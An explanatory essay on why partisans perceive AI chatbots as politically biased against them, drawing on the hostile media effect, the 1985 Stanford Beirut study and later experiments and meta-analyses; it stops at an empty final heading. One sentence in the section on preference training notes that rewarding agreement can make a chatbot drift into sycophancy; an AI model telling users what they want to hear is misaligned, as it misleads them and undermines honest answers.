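# Why partisans see AI chatbots as biased against them, and what their complaints are worth

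## Measured slant, perceived slant and the hostile media effect

The hostile media effect is the tendency of people on opposite sides of a controversy to see the same coverage as biased against their own side. Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper named it in 1985, after showing news from Beirut to pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students. By the time Perloff reviewed the research thirty years later, scores of experiments and surveys had extended their findings. Most of that work concerns journalism, but AI chatbots now answer political questions and attract similar accusations. In the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) describes worries in both parties. President Trump and other conservatives accuse chatbots of bias against them, while Trump's executive order demanding neutral AI tools made Democrats fear a tilt to the right.

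An invented example shows how the same answer can annoy both Republicans and Democrats. Someone asks a chatbot whether Congress should raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. The chatbot replies that a rise would increase the pay of many low earners, that some employers would cut jobs or hours, and that economists disagree about how many. A Republican reader notices that the answer states the benefit first and without qualification, but describes the job losses as uncertain. To a Democratic reader, the answer gives a business lobby's familiar warning the same weight as people's ability to pay the rent. Both conclude that the company behind the chatbot is against them.

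Real readers do sometimes react like this. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to rate AI answers on divisive issues. Some of these were balanced responses, which give the case for each side and endorse neither. One participant rejected a balanced response on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". But only a minority reacted this way, and on average both sides approved of the balanced responses, so the minimum-wage story should not be taken as typical.

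Two such complaints might be evidence about the answer or about the readers. Albert Gunther, who has run many of the experiments on news, told UW–Madison CALS, the news service of his university's agriculture and life sciences college, that journalists should beware of overreacting to partisans' complaints. He added that news can certainly be biased, and that "audiences can be biased also". To interpret the complaints, a developer has to separate the slant measured in an answer from the slant readers perceive in it, because "bias" can mean either.

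Measured slant is the political lean of a text or a model as scored by a stated procedure. Schaul asked each model more than two dozen political questions, limited the answers to 30 words, and recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, while Google's Gemini gave both sides more than 90 percent of the time. Other researchers give models opinion questionnaires or compare their answers with the positions of political parties. A score depends on the procedure used, so it is not necessarily true. As Stray and colleagues point out, nobody has argued that the zero point of a political opinion test is neutral.

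Perceived slant is the lean a reader reports seeing. Researchers may ask readers to rate it on a scale from one side to the other, or they may ask whether readers agree that a response is biased against their view, as Stray and colleagues did.

The difference between measured and perceived slant matters in practice because people's judgements help to shape the chatbot. A company first trains a model on large collections of text, much of it from the internet. Then, in a step called preference training, it hires people to score the model's answers, as Schaul notes, and adjusts the model towards the kinds of answers they rate higher. Human raters cannot score every answer, so developers commonly use their ratings to train a reward model, which scores answers in their place. Developers can also use ratings from ordinary users. All these people can report only the slant they perceive. If they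 mark down fair answers as hostile, training will push the chatbot away from fair answers. If they reward agreement, the chatbot may drift into sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

### An illustrative formula

Measured and perceived slant can come apart for several reasons, and a small formula helps to keep the reasons distinct. It is an illustration, not a published result:

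p = (s + d − n) + c

Negative numbers stand for the left and positive numbers for the right. The perceived slant is p, and the answer's measured position is s. The term d is the reader's misperception of the content, as when someone remembers only the half of an answer that went against them. The reader's neutral point, n, is the position on the scale that they regard as fair. The term c is the shift caused by beliefs about the source. A source cue, meaning information about who produced the text, such as a byline, a brand or a warning about the maker, can trigger this shift, but it does not always make the text seem more hostile. A reader who follows the machine heuristic, the rule of thumb that machines are more objective than people, may see less slant in a text after learning that an AI wrote it.

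Suppose both readers understand the answer correctly and have no beliefs about its source, so d and c are zero. The Republican's neutral point is +2 and the Democrat's is −2. If the answer is slightly to the left, at s = −1, the Republican perceives −1 − 2 = −3, a clear lean to the left, and the Democrat perceives −1 + 2 = +1, a mild lean to the right. Both see the answer as slanted against their own side, even though they understand it correctly.

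If an answer is further to the left, at s = −3, the Republican perceives −5 and the Democrat −1, so both see a lean to the left. In this weaker pattern, called the relative hostile media effect, the two sides may agree on the direction of a slant, but the side it disfavours sees more of it.

| Measured slant (s) | Republican perceives | Democrat perceives | Gap | Directions reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
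| −3 | −5 | −1 | 4 | both left |
| −1 | −3 | +1 | 4 | each against own side |
| +1 | −1 | +3 | 4 | each against own side |
| +3 | +1 | +5 | 4 | both right |

The two readers' perceived slants differ by 4 in every row, because subtracting one reader's equation from the other's cancels s and leaves only the distance between their neutral points. We therefore can't learn anything about the answer's slant from the size of the disagreement, but we can learn something from the directions the readers report. With these numbers, they see opposite slants only when s is between −2 and +2. If both report a lean to the left, s must be below −2.

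A developer who moves the answer from −3 to −1 removes two thirds of its measured slant. The Republican still complains, though less. The Democrat, who used to find the answer a little too far left, now finds it too far right by the same amount. The two parties therefore make as many complaints as before, but now they allege opposite slants.

This assumes that neutral points stay fixed while the answer's slant changes, but they may move too. A person who reads balanced responses every day might come to see them as normal. Some evidence also suggests that the gap changes with the slant. Feldman (2011), in *Partisan Differences in Opinionated News Perceptions*, ran three online experiments with opinionated news and found the relative effect, but partisans differed more over the host than over the story. A chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication* raises the possibility that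 partisans stop disagreeing about a story's bias when it is obvious enough. Rating scales can also make the gap look smaller than it is. On a scale that ends at −5, the Republican in the first row of the table could not give a lower rating to a more slanted answer.

Very different readers can also give identical ratings. Suppose both neutral points are zero and the answer's slant is s = −1. If the Republican misreads the answer as two points further left than it is, and the Democrat misreads it as two points further right, they report −3 and +1, as before. Beliefs about the source could produce the same two ratings.

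Psychologists have debated these possibilities for decades, using different terms. The Handbook chapter reviews three accounts that assume the reader pays attention to the content. In selective recall, partisans remember the unfavourable parts best. In selective categorisation, they take in the same passages as everyone else but class more of them as hostile. Both would appear in the formula as d. In different standards, the two sides agree on what a text contains but disagree on what a fair text would contain, which is a difference in n. Some early experiments favoured different standards, but later and more stringent tests favoured selective categorisation. If that carries over to chatbots, the worked cases above attribute too much of the disagreement to n. The calculation of the gap would still hold as long as each side's misreading stayed the same size from one answer to the next.

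Beliefs about the source are harder to isolate. Experimenters can change the byline and leave the text alone, so any change in the ratings comes from the source cue. But the Handbook chapter leaves open whether readers who expect bias skip the text and judge by the label, or read the text differently because of the label. In the second case c works through d, and the formula oversimplifies by adding them as separate terms.

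We also shouldn't expect c to be equal for the two parties. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment on warnings about ChatGPT, Republicans who had received no warning were more likely than Democrats to call the chatbot biased against their party. They may have got that impression from conservative media or from the chatbot's own answers, and we can't tell which from the rating alone. Blind ratings, in which readers judge a text without knowing which model or author produced it, remove only part of the problem if readers still know that an AI wrote it, as they did in the study by Stray and colleagues.

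### Evidence for the strong claim and for the relative one

The strong claim is that each side sees hostility towards itself. To support it, researchers need people from both sides to rate the same text on a scale with a midpoint, and each group's average has to fall on the side of the midpoint that indicates hostility towards that group.

Christen, Kannaovakun and Gunther (2002), in *Hostile Media Perceptions*, got this result with an article they wrote about the 1997 strike at the delivery company UPS. They gave the company and the Teamsters union about equal space. On a scale from −5 (biased against the Teamsters) to +5 (biased in their favour), 84 UPS managers rated the article +1.2 on average and 51 union members rated it −1.1. A group of 54 students who supported neither side rated it +0.4, which was not reliably different from zero. Students who merely leaned towards one side did not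 show the pattern and, if anything, thought the article slightly favoured the side they liked. A voter who ticks "Republican" on a survey may be more like those students than like a manager during a strike, so a party label is not enough reason to assume a neutral point of +2.

If the two averages differ but fall on the same side of the midpoint, the evidence supports only the relative claim. Opinions about real chatbots seem closer to this case. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans judged answers from 24 models. On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, and Republicans saw the stronger slant. This pattern matches the row at s = −3 rather than the row at s = −1.

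Pooled figures from the news experiments need careful reading for the same reason. Krismer's thesis at the University of Vienna, *The Hostile Media Effect* (2020), combined 46 results from 23 studies and found a substantial average effect of 0.67 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.42 to 0.93). Krismer calculated this from the gap between the two partisan groups' average ratings, and a gap of any size can occur when both groups see the same lean. The average therefore shows that partisans disagree about slant, but not how often each side feels wronged. Krismer also found no significant difference between studies of the original effect and studies of the relative one. A gap that stays constant whatever the slant would produce that result, although with 23 studies a real difference could easily go undetected.

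Some common kinds of evidence cannot support even the relative claim. Krismer left out surveys that asked people about news coverage in general, since two partisans may have different coverage in mind, and studies that asked how biased a programme was without asking in which direction. Complaints about chatbots often have both defects. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth who helped run the study of 24 models, told Schaul, "Both Democrats and Republicans don't trust AI to be neutral". That could mean either that each party feels attacked or that both agree chatbots lean left and one minds more.

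The boldest version of the strong claim is that partisans see hostility whatever the measured slant. A single balanced text cannot establish this. Researchers would have to vary the slant widely and find that each side still sees bias against itself, even in texts that plainly favour it. The formula rules that out if neutral points are fixed and partisans read the slant correctly, because at some point to the left of −2 the Democrat stops seeing the text as hostile and starts seeing it as slanted in the Democrats' favour.

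## The 1985 Stanford study of news from Beirut

Three days before the 1980 US presidential election, psychologists at Stanford telephoned 160 registered voters and asked whether the media had favoured any candidate. Most (66 percent) thought coverage had generally been fair, but among those who thought the media had taken sides, 89 percent believed the bias was against their own candidate. *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, the 1985 paper by Vallone, Ross and Lepper, breaks this figure down by candidate. Among voters who saw favouritism, 83 percent of Jimmy Carter's supporters thought the media favoured Ronald Reagan, 96 percent of Reagan's supporters thought the media favoured Carter, and 88 percent of supporters of the third candidate, John Anderson, thought the media were biased against him.

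The 89 percent figure describes a minority of the voters surveyed. Even if everyone who did not call the media fair saw favouritism, that would be about 54 people. About 48 of them, or three in ten of all the voters surveyed, would have felt that the bias was against their candidate. The survey is better evidence of which side people think the media favour than of how often people accuse the media of bias.

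It also had a flaw, which the researchers pointed out. Each voter judged whatever coverage he or she happened to have seen. People who had mostly watched reports that flattered their candidate may have called the media fair, while people who had watched more even-handed reports called them hostile. Two letters to *Time* magazine made a better comparison, because both readers complained about the same profile of Reagan. One called it a hatchet job, and the other asked why the magazine hadn't simply endorsed him.

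After the election, the researchers tried to reproduce that contrast in several pilot studies. They gave Carter and Reagan supporters specific newspaper and magazine articles and found no general tendency to see hostile rather than friendly bias. Few of these participants felt strongly about either man, and the campaign was over. Vallone and colleagues concluded that partisans do not always see hostility and that the questions alone did not produce the effect. They then looked for an issue that aroused stronger and more lasting loyalties. Their eventual results therefore show how strong the effect can be among committed people, and shouldn't be read as an estimate of its usual strength.

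### The puzzle of biased assimilation

Ross and Lepper had a theoretical reason to find hostile perceptions odd. In a study they had done with Charles Lord a few years earlier, people had tended to find support for their own views in mixed evidence. The researchers gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder, one concluding that it does and one that it doesn't. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing. This is biased assimilation, in which people accept evidence that suits their view at face value and look hard for faults in evidence that threatens it.

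Guess and Coppock (2020) reported the figures from a 1979 experiment and repeated it. The original researchers surveyed 151 students and selected 48 with strong, consistent opinions on the death penalty, 24 on each side. The students read two made-up studies, one favourable to the death penalty and one unfavourable. For each, they read the result, then the methods and some criticisms, and scored the study's quality from −8 to +8. Supporters gave the favourable study an average of 1.5 and the unfavourable one −1.6. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3, rating both poorly but the one they disagreed with much lower. In 2014, 118 people recruited online produced the same pattern, with a gap between the two scores of 3.2 points among supporters and 2.8 among opponents.

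A second claim from 1979 has held up less well. After reading both studies, supporters of the death penalty reported becoming 1.5 points more favourable to it, and opponents 1.7 points less favourable. Lord and colleagues concluded that mixed evidence polarises people. But every participant had read the same mixture, so there was no control group. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against, both sides moved in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao had already concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that polarisation was "real but infrequent".

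The explanation of hostile perceptions needs only the first claim, or most of it. Someone who habitually accepts friendly evidence and discounts the rest will come to believe that most of the good evidence is on their side. A news report that presents the two cases as equally strong will then seem unrepresentative to them, and they will suspect whoever selected the material. On this account, people can find support in mixed evidence and hostility in mixed news without contradiction, because the students in 1979 were judging evidence, while a television viewer who complains of bias is judging an editor. But neither the original experiment nor the repeat followed anyone for long enough to see whether a habit of judging friendly evidence leniently and other evidence harshly develops into a settled conviction.

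### Thirty-six minutes of network news

In September 1982 Israeli troops moved into West Beirut, and Lebanese Christian militiamen massacred civilians in the refugee camps of Sabra and Chatila. Within six weeks Vallone and colleagues were recruiting Stanford students to watch American coverage of these events, some from introductory psychology classes and the rest from pro-Arab and pro-Israeli student associations. Of the 144 participants, 68 described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as generally pro-Arab, and 49 as neutral or mixed. The partisans disagreed about the facts before they saw any of the coverage. On average the pro-Israeli students assigned 22 percent of the responsibility for the massacre to Israel, and the pro-Arab students assigned 57 percent.

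The students all watched the same six segments from NBC, ABC and CBS, which were broadcast between 15 and 24 September and lasted 36 minutes in all. The researchers picked them for their detail and amount of film. Students watched in groups of six to twelve, then filled in a questionnaire. The groups usually had mixed sympathies, and the students generally didn't know one another's views.

| Question | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
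|---|---|---|---|
| Overall treatment of Israel (1 = strongly biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = strongly biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Standards applied to Israel, relative to other countries (1 = higher, 7 = lower) | 2.1 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Attention to Israel's role in the massacre (1 = too much, 9 = not enough) | 2.9 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| References to Israel recalled as favourable / unfavourable | 16% / 57% | 19% / 54% | 42% / 26% |
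| Neutral viewers expected to become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |
| Personal views of the programmes' editors (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

The first row gives the main result. The two partisan averages lie on opposite sides of 5, each in the hostile direction, so the study supports the strong claim as well as the relative one. The gap of 3.8 points on a scale from 1 to 9 is far too large to be due to chance.

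In their more specific complaints, pro-Israeli students thought the networks had blamed Israel where they would have excused another country, while pro-Arab students thought the networks had excused Israel where they would have blamed another country. The pro-Israeli students also took the editors to be somewhat anti-Israel and the pro-Arab students took them to be somewhat pro-Israel, though both groups were judging only from the same 36 minutes of tape.

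The figures for recalled references are percentages that the students estimated afterwards from memory. Vedantam (2006), in the *Washington Post* article *Two Views of the Same News Find Opposite Biases*, wrongly presents them as counts, with pro-Arab students hearing 42 favourable references and pro-Israeli students 16. The difference matters when we ask what the students actually perceived.

Each side also expected the broadcasts to turn neutral viewers against it. That fear may have been misplaced. Christen and colleagues note that when Perloff later showed news footage of the war to students who supported neither side, the students' attitudes towards Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) did not change.

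### Different standards or different perceptions

Vallone and colleagues proposed two mechanisms to explain these results. The first, n in the formula, is different standards of fairness. Ross explained to Vedantam that if one person thinks the world is black and another thinks it is white, both will say that someone who calls it grey is biased.

The second mechanism is a difference in what people perceive or remember. The researchers compared it with a famous 1954 study in which Dartmouth and Princeton supporters watched a film of a rough football match between their teams and seemed to see two different games, each with their own team as the injured party. The Beirut result was stranger, because each side thought the news portrayed its own people as the villains. As evidence for this mechanism, the researchers pointed out that the two sides differed in the references they recalled and in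 their predictions about neutral viewers. Students who perceived the same content but judged it by different standards should have agreed on both.

The researchers then tested whether the difference in perception could fully account for the difference in bias ratings. They used analysis of covariance, which compares groups while holding another measured quantity constant, in this case perceived content. Suppose a pro-Israeli and a pro-Arab student both recall that 30 percent of the references to Israel were favourable and 40 percent unfavourable. If misperception fully explained the difference in ratings, these two students should give the programme the same rating for bias. The analysis estimates whether they would, using data from all 95 partisans.

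With perceived content held constant, the difference between the groups in overall bias ratings remained large (F(1, 92) = 30.89, p < .001, where F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them). Large differences also remained in their complaints about standards, attention to Israel's role, and the relative strength of the case for and against Israel. Vallone and colleagues concluded that both mechanisms had contributed.

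The formula makes it easier to see what this establishes. Let positive numbers stand for coverage in Israel's favour. Writing A for the average pro-Arab student and I for the average pro-Israeli one, the gap in their ratings is

p(A) − p(I) = [d(A) − d(I)] + [n(I) − n(A)] + [c(A) − c(I)] = 3.8

The programme's own slant, s, cancels out, as it did in the worked example about the minimum wage. Holding perceived content constant removes the first bracket. The researchers attributed the remaining difference to standards, the second bracket, but it also includes the third bracket, which is whatever the two groups believed about American television networks before watching. Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken (1994), in *The Causes of Hostile Media Judgments*, later found that such prior beliefs, together with attitudes to the issue, accounted for hostile judgments. The Stanford team reported no measure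 of these beliefs, so some of the difference they attributed to standards, n, could be due to prior beliefs, c.

Some of the difference attributed to standards may also be a difference in perception. Two students might recall the same percentages of favourable and unfavourable references, while one of them remembers a single unfavourable item, such as a shot of bodies in the camp, as overwhelming everything else. They perceived different programmes, but the percentages don't record this, so the analysis would count it as a difference in standards. The error could also run the other way. A student who has already decided that the coverage was hostile may give percentages to match, in which case the supposed misperception is a result of the verdict. It seems safe to say that perceived content did not explain everything, but we can't tell from the study how much each mechanism contributed.

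The researchers thought the predictions about neutral viewers were their best evidence that perceptions really differed. Partisans would surely prefer to believe that the coverage would win neutral viewers to their side, so when they predict the opposite, they presumably mean it. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive. A partisan could perceive the content accurately and still make the same prediction, reasoning that a report without essential history will mislead people who don't already know it.

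The study also could not show where the difference arose. Partisans might pay closer attention when someone attacks their side, or they might remember attacks better because nobody on screen gave a forceful enough reply. Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken found that their participants tended to classify specific items in a direction favourable to their own attitude, which should have made the coverage seem less hostile to them. Later tests, reviewed in *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication*, point instead towards partisans classifying items as hostile to their side.

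### Why the better informed saw more bias

In this study, partisans who rated their knowledge of the conflict more highly tended to see more bias against their own side, though one might expect knowledge to help people recognise fair coverage. The correlation between self-rated knowledge and perceived bias against Israel was .31 among the pro-Israeli students and −.41 among the pro-Arab students. The second figure is negative because pro-Arab students who rated their knowledge more highly tended to see less bias against Israel and more in its favour. Both relationships are moderate. Squaring the correlations suggests that self-rated knowledge accounts for about 10 percent of the variation in perceived bias among the pro-Israeli students and 17 percent among the pro-Arab students.

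Vallone and colleagues offer a fairly charitable explanation, which is that people who know more can think of more that a programme left out. Ross gave Vedantam the example of a report that shows a missile killing civilians. Partisans on the side that fired it want the report to include the events that led up to the strike and might have justified it, and the best-informed partisans can list more of these events. In the formula, more knowledge would move the two sides' neutral points further apart.

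But knowledge may not be the cause. Students who said they knew more also said they cared more, and the two self-ratings were so closely related (r = .74) that the researchers could not properly separate them. Still, perceived bias was consistently more strongly related to knowledge than to emotional involvement, which suggests that knowledge is not just a proxy for involvement. However, people who follow a conflict closely may also get much of their information from their own side, and the researchers had no way to check that.

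Self-ratings are a weak measure of knowledge, since confident people may overrate themselves. The researchers also set a 16-item factual quiz, which gave consistent though generally weaker results, but they put little weight on it because some of the "correct" answers were in dispute. Still, the finding makes it hard to dismiss accusations of bias as ignorance, or to trust an accusation merely because the accuser knows the subject well.

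### Were the neutral viewers right?

The partisans contradicted each other, but on every measure the neutral students were closer to the pro-Israeli students than to the pro-Arab ones. They gave the coverage an average of 3.8, which is 1.2 points below fair and means they thought it somewhat biased against Israel. The chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication* says neutral viewers found the coverage relatively balanced, which is a generous reading of that score.

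Neutral students recalled 19 percent of references as favourable to Israel and 54 percent as unfavourable, nearly the same as the pro-Israeli students. The two groups also made nearly the same prediction about how neutral viewers would react. If we took the neutral students as the standard of accuracy, we would have to conclude that only the pro-Arab students had misperceived the content, and that the pro-Israeli students differed from accurate observers mainly in how they judged its fairness. The hostile media effect would then be one-sided, which would have suited Israel's supporters much better, as they were complaining bitterly about the press at the time.

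Vallone and colleagues refused to draw this conclusion, for two reasons. American public opinion had generally favoured Israel over its Arab opponents, so students who called themselves neutral may have been more pro-Israeli than they realised. In the formula, their neutral point may have been above zero. This argument was weaker in the autumn of 1982 than it would have been a year earlier. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Poll shows US public's support for Israel eroding*, 32 percent of Americans in a Gallup poll after the massacre sympathised with Israel and 28 percent with the Arab nations, compared with 49 and 10 percent in July 1981. But a national poll is weak evidence about 49 Stanford students, some of whom may well have kept assumptions they had formed earlier.

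The second reason was that only the neutral students who knew relatively little about the conflict shared the view that the coverage was biased against Israel. Those who knew about as much as a typical partisan gave ratings midway between the two partisan groups. The midpoint between 2.9 and 6.7 is 4.8, almost exactly "fair". This is suggestive, but splitting the 49 neutral students at the median left only about two dozen on each side. The researchers concluded cautiously that both partisan groups saw a degree of bias that more neutral people did not see, but that the neutral people were "not necessarily more accurate or discerning".

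### Who took part, and what they watched

The participants were unusual even for a student sample. Many had joined an association devoted to one side of the conflict, and all had agreed to take part in what the researchers described as a study of media coverage. Only 27 of the students were pro-Arab. People who join such associations care more than most, and no general pattern of hostility had appeared in the failed pilots, where participants didn't care. The description of the study may also have encouraged the students to look for bias, but that is probably not the full explanation, because the researchers asked people in the pilots to judge coverage too.

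The issue was just as unusual. Vallone and colleagues wondered whether the Middle East conflict's long history and strong passions, and television's reliance on images, had contributed to the result. When Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken showed television coverage to partisans on two issues, those on the Middle East again saw bias against their own side, but those on abortion did so much less consistently. Americans also feel strongly about abortion, so strong feelings may not be enough to produce the effect. A few paragraphs from a chatbot about school vouchers or the minimum wage may not provoke the reaction that film of a massacre provoked in committed activists.

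The authors say plainly that they had no measure of objective fairness, and they left it to others to analyse the content of the tapes. The slant, s, is therefore unknown. One of the two groups may have been substantially right about the coverage, so we can't say that both complaints were unfounded. The main finding still holds, because the same 36 minutes cannot, by any single standard, be biased on balance both against Israel and in its favour. Either at least one group misjudged the tapes or the two were using different standards.

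Content analysis might not have settled the dispute anyway, since partisans were producing it too. JTA's *Behind the Headlines Documentary Criticizes NBC News for Biased Lebanon Coverage* describes a film by the pro-Israel organisation Americans for a Safe Israel that examined NBC's evening news from June to August 1982 and accused the network of advocating for the PLO. Those broadcasts came before the massacre, so the film can't be used to judge the Stanford tapes. Jalbert (1984) wrote in *'News Speak' about the Lebanon War* that the debate over the objectivity of American coverage "rages on".

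Later researchers could avoid some of this difficulty by writing the news themselves. Christen and colleagues wrote an article about the UPS strike that let each side speak first equally often. They tested it on 20 students, and those who were neutral towards both the company and the union saw no bias in it. That is a better check than the Beirut study had, but it relies on the judgement of neutral readers, which the Stanford researchers had declined to treat as the truth.

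## Later news experiments that varied the author, the audience and the slant

Once researchers wrote the news articles themselves, they could give everyone the same article and tell different readers different things about it. Albert Gunther used this method to study why partisans see mixed evidence as supporting their views but mixed news as hostile to them, a puzzle raised by the Stanford work.

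### One text about genetically modified food

Gunther and Schmitt (2004), in *Mapping Boundaries of the Hostile Media Effect*, gave supporters and opponents of genetically modified (GM) food a text on the subject. Some readers believed it came from a national newspaper, and others believed it was a college student's essay. According to the UW-Madison College of Agricultural and Life Sciences' *Hostile media or fair and balanced reporting?*, the supporters were biotechnology researchers, the opponents belonged to an anti-GM food cooperative, and neutral readers called the article fair. Partisans who thought they were reading a newspaper saw bias against their own side. Those who thought they were reading an essay did not, and on some measures they saw it as favouring their view. Krismer calculated the gap between the two sides' ratings as 0.81 standard deviations for the newspaper version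 and 0.12 for the essay.

That comparison changed both the author and the audience, since a newspaper story has a professional author and a large audience, while a student's essay has an amateur author and perhaps one reader. In *Broad Reach or Biased Source?* (2006), Gunther and Liebhart varied the two separately by crediting the same text on GM food to a journalist or a student, and presenting it as reaching a large or a small audience.

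Krismer lists four effects from this experiment without labelling them. The sample sizes form two pairs that each add up to 314, so Krismer probably divided the same 314 partisans once by author and once by audience. In one division, the gap was 0.50 standard deviations for the version more like mass media and 0.02 for the other version. In the second, the gaps were 0.55 and −0.16. The negative figure means each side saw the text as slightly favourable to itself, though a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

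On this reading, the author and the audience both mattered. If their effects add together, a journalist's article for a large audience would produce a gap of about 0.8, close to the 0.81 the newspaper story produced in 2004. If the four effects instead come from four separate groups, audience size would explain nearly all the difference and authorship almost none. Either way, readers found the text more hostile when they thought many people would see it.

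Gunther attributes the fading of the effect to a difference in what readers worry about in the two settings. According to *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication*, people compare a text that has a small audience only with their own opinion, which they protect by favouring whatever supports it. When they expect a large audience, they start to worry about the text's effect on everyone else, and passages that would otherwise seem harmless look dangerous. This explanation draws on the third-person effect, the tendency to think that the media influence other people more than oneself.

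There is little evidence on audience size, though. Only three of Krismer's 23 studies included a text with a small audience, and two of those were Gunther's. The third was Brubaker's 2012 dissertation on hostile media perceptions online, where the gaps were 0.55 and 0.50 for texts with a small audience and 0.52 for one with a large audience. It is also unclear what the theory predicts for chatbots, because one person reads each answer but may well suspect that millions of others are getting similar ones.

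### The same story from Fox and from CNN

Other researchers kept the text constant and changed the outlet. Arpan and Raney (2003), in *An Experimental Investigation of News Source and the Hostile Media Effect*, gave 203 people a balanced story about their home-town college football team. Fans found it less hostile when it came from the home-town newspaper than from a paper in a rival or neutral town. In an Indonesian experiment described in the Handbook chapter, students thought an article was biased against Christians when it appeared in a Muslim newspaper and against Muslims when it appeared in a Christian one.

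People in such experiments could be reacting to an outlet they already distrust, with their politics having little to do with it. In *Hostile media perception affects news bias, but not news sharing intentions*, Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz (2022) tried to separate these explanations with two online experiments in the summer of 2020, one on police conduct with 817 Americans and one on COVID-19 norms with 819. They pre-registered both, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. Two to three weeks before each experiment, they asked participants about their political views, how biased they thought Fox News and CNN were, and their attitudes to the police or to social distancing.

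Each participant then read one short, neutrally worded report of a real event, labeled as either Fox News or CNN. In the police story, an officer either killed or saved a civilian. In the COVID-19 story, people either protested against social distancing orders or complied with them. Participants rated the report's bias from 0 to 4 and their willingness to share it on social media from 0 to 3.

The table shows how the difference between the CNN and Fox versions changed with each step towards the conservative end of a seven-point political scale.

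| Story | Change in perceived bias (CNN minus Fox) | Change in willingness to share (CNN minus Fox) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer kills a civilian | +0.15 | −0.04 |
| Officer saves a civilian | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| Protest against distancing | +0.23 | −0.07 |
| Compliance with distancing | +0.20 | −0.11 |

Six steps separate an extreme liberal from an extreme conservative, so for the protest story the CNN label's effect on perceived bias differs between them by about 6 × 0.23 = 1.4 points, a large difference on a scale from 0 to 4. The label reliably changed how biased the report seemed in three of the four stories. The exception was the story about an officer who saved a civilian, perhaps because few people on either side would object to it.

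The results for sharing were much weaker. Only the compliance story showed a reliable difference, and Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz considered even that unconvincing. They concluded that people may see a report as biased without becoming less willing to share it. But all four estimates are in the predicted direction, and their rough average, weighted by precision, is −0.06 (standard error 0.02), which looks more like a small effect than none. The researchers also measured only people's stated willingness to share, rather than actual sharing.

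The scale for perceived bias did not record which side the bias favored, so a conservative who called the CNN report biased may not have meant biased against conservatives, although that seems likely. The researchers also found that adjusting for people's earlier opinions of the two outlets barely changed the results, and took this as evidence of political motives. That inference seems too strong. A belief that CNN is biased should affect ratings mainly when the report has a CNN label, but an ordinary statistical adjustment applies equally to both labels and would miss this difference.

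### Articles with a real slant

All these texts were meant to be neutral. In 2001 Gunther, Christen, Liebhart and Chia studied partisans on the use of primates in research and introduced the term "relative hostile media effect" for reactions to news that is not neutral. In the two results Krismer took from their work, both sides on average saw the news as leaning the same way, but their average ratings still differed by 0.89 standard deviations in one result and 1.35 in the other.

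The experiments in *Partisan Differences in Opinionated News Perceptions* show this with openly opinionated programmes. Audiences as a whole saw more bias in opinionated news than in ordinary news. But partisans who agreed with a programme saw less bias in it than non-partisans did, and partisans on the other side saw the most. The formula gives the same order. In the earlier example, the Republican perceived a text at +3 as +1 and the Democrat perceived it as +5. A non-partisan with a neutral point of zero would perceive it as +3.

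This is evidence against the most extreme version of the strong claim, that partisans see hostility whatever the measured slant. A partisan who sees only a mild lean in a friendly programme underestimates its slant but does not see it as hostile. Big Think's *The Psychology of Why the Right and the Left Believe in Media Bias* points out the risk here, that people will fail to recognise bias that suits them. Someone who collects only complaints would miss this mistake.

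Krismer's average gap between the two groups was 0.83 standard deviations for the original effect and 0.35 for the relative one. This difference does not show that slanted articles divide people less than balanced ones, because Krismer classified results by where the two groups' averages fell, not by the slant of the article. That method favours large gaps in the first category. Suppose the two averages are centred one point to the left of the midpoint. If they are three points apart, they fall at −2.5 and +0.5, on opposite sides of the midpoint, and count as the original effect. If they are one point apart, they fall at −1.5 and −0.5, both to the left of it, and count as the relative effect. The classification would therefore produce a difference even if slant had no influence on the size of the gap.

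### The size of the effect and the role of involvement

In a 2011 meta-analysis of 34 studies, *Is the Media Biased Against Me?*, Hansen and Kim found an average correlation of .296 (95 percent confidence interval .223 to .367) between the side people took and the bias they saw. For two groups of equal size, that is a gap of about 0.62 standard deviations. Krismer's later figure of 0.67 is close, even though only 12 of the studies appear in both analyses.

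Hansen and Kim also looked for features of the studies that made the effect larger or smaller. The medium (newspapers or television) and the method (experiment or survey) made no reliable difference. Only involvement mattered, with a larger effect among people who had a stronger connection to the issue, but the effect also appeared among people with little connection to it.

Hansen and Kim's result for involvement was only just statistically significant (p = .045), and Krismer criticised their method. They counted members of interest groups as highly involved and randomly chosen people as uninvolved, though a random voter may care intensely about politics. They also used a form of regression that gives small and large studies equal weight. Krismer's own analysis found no reliable effect of involvement, but it has a worse problem, because it counted people as highly involved only if the researchers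 had first measured their attitudes and excluded those near the middle. That rule wrongly classifies the UPS managers and Teamsters whom Christen and colleagues surveyed about the strike as having low involvement.

The results also vary widely around these averages. Krismer's 46 results run from −0.49, where each side saw the news as friendly, to 2.24 for the Beirut study, and about 80 percent of the variation is between studies. More recent studies tended to find smaller effects, though the Beirut study may account for part of that trend because it is the oldest and found the largest effect. An average of 0.6 or 0.7 is therefore a poor guide to how large the effect will be for a new kind of text.

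### Four explanations and where they disagree

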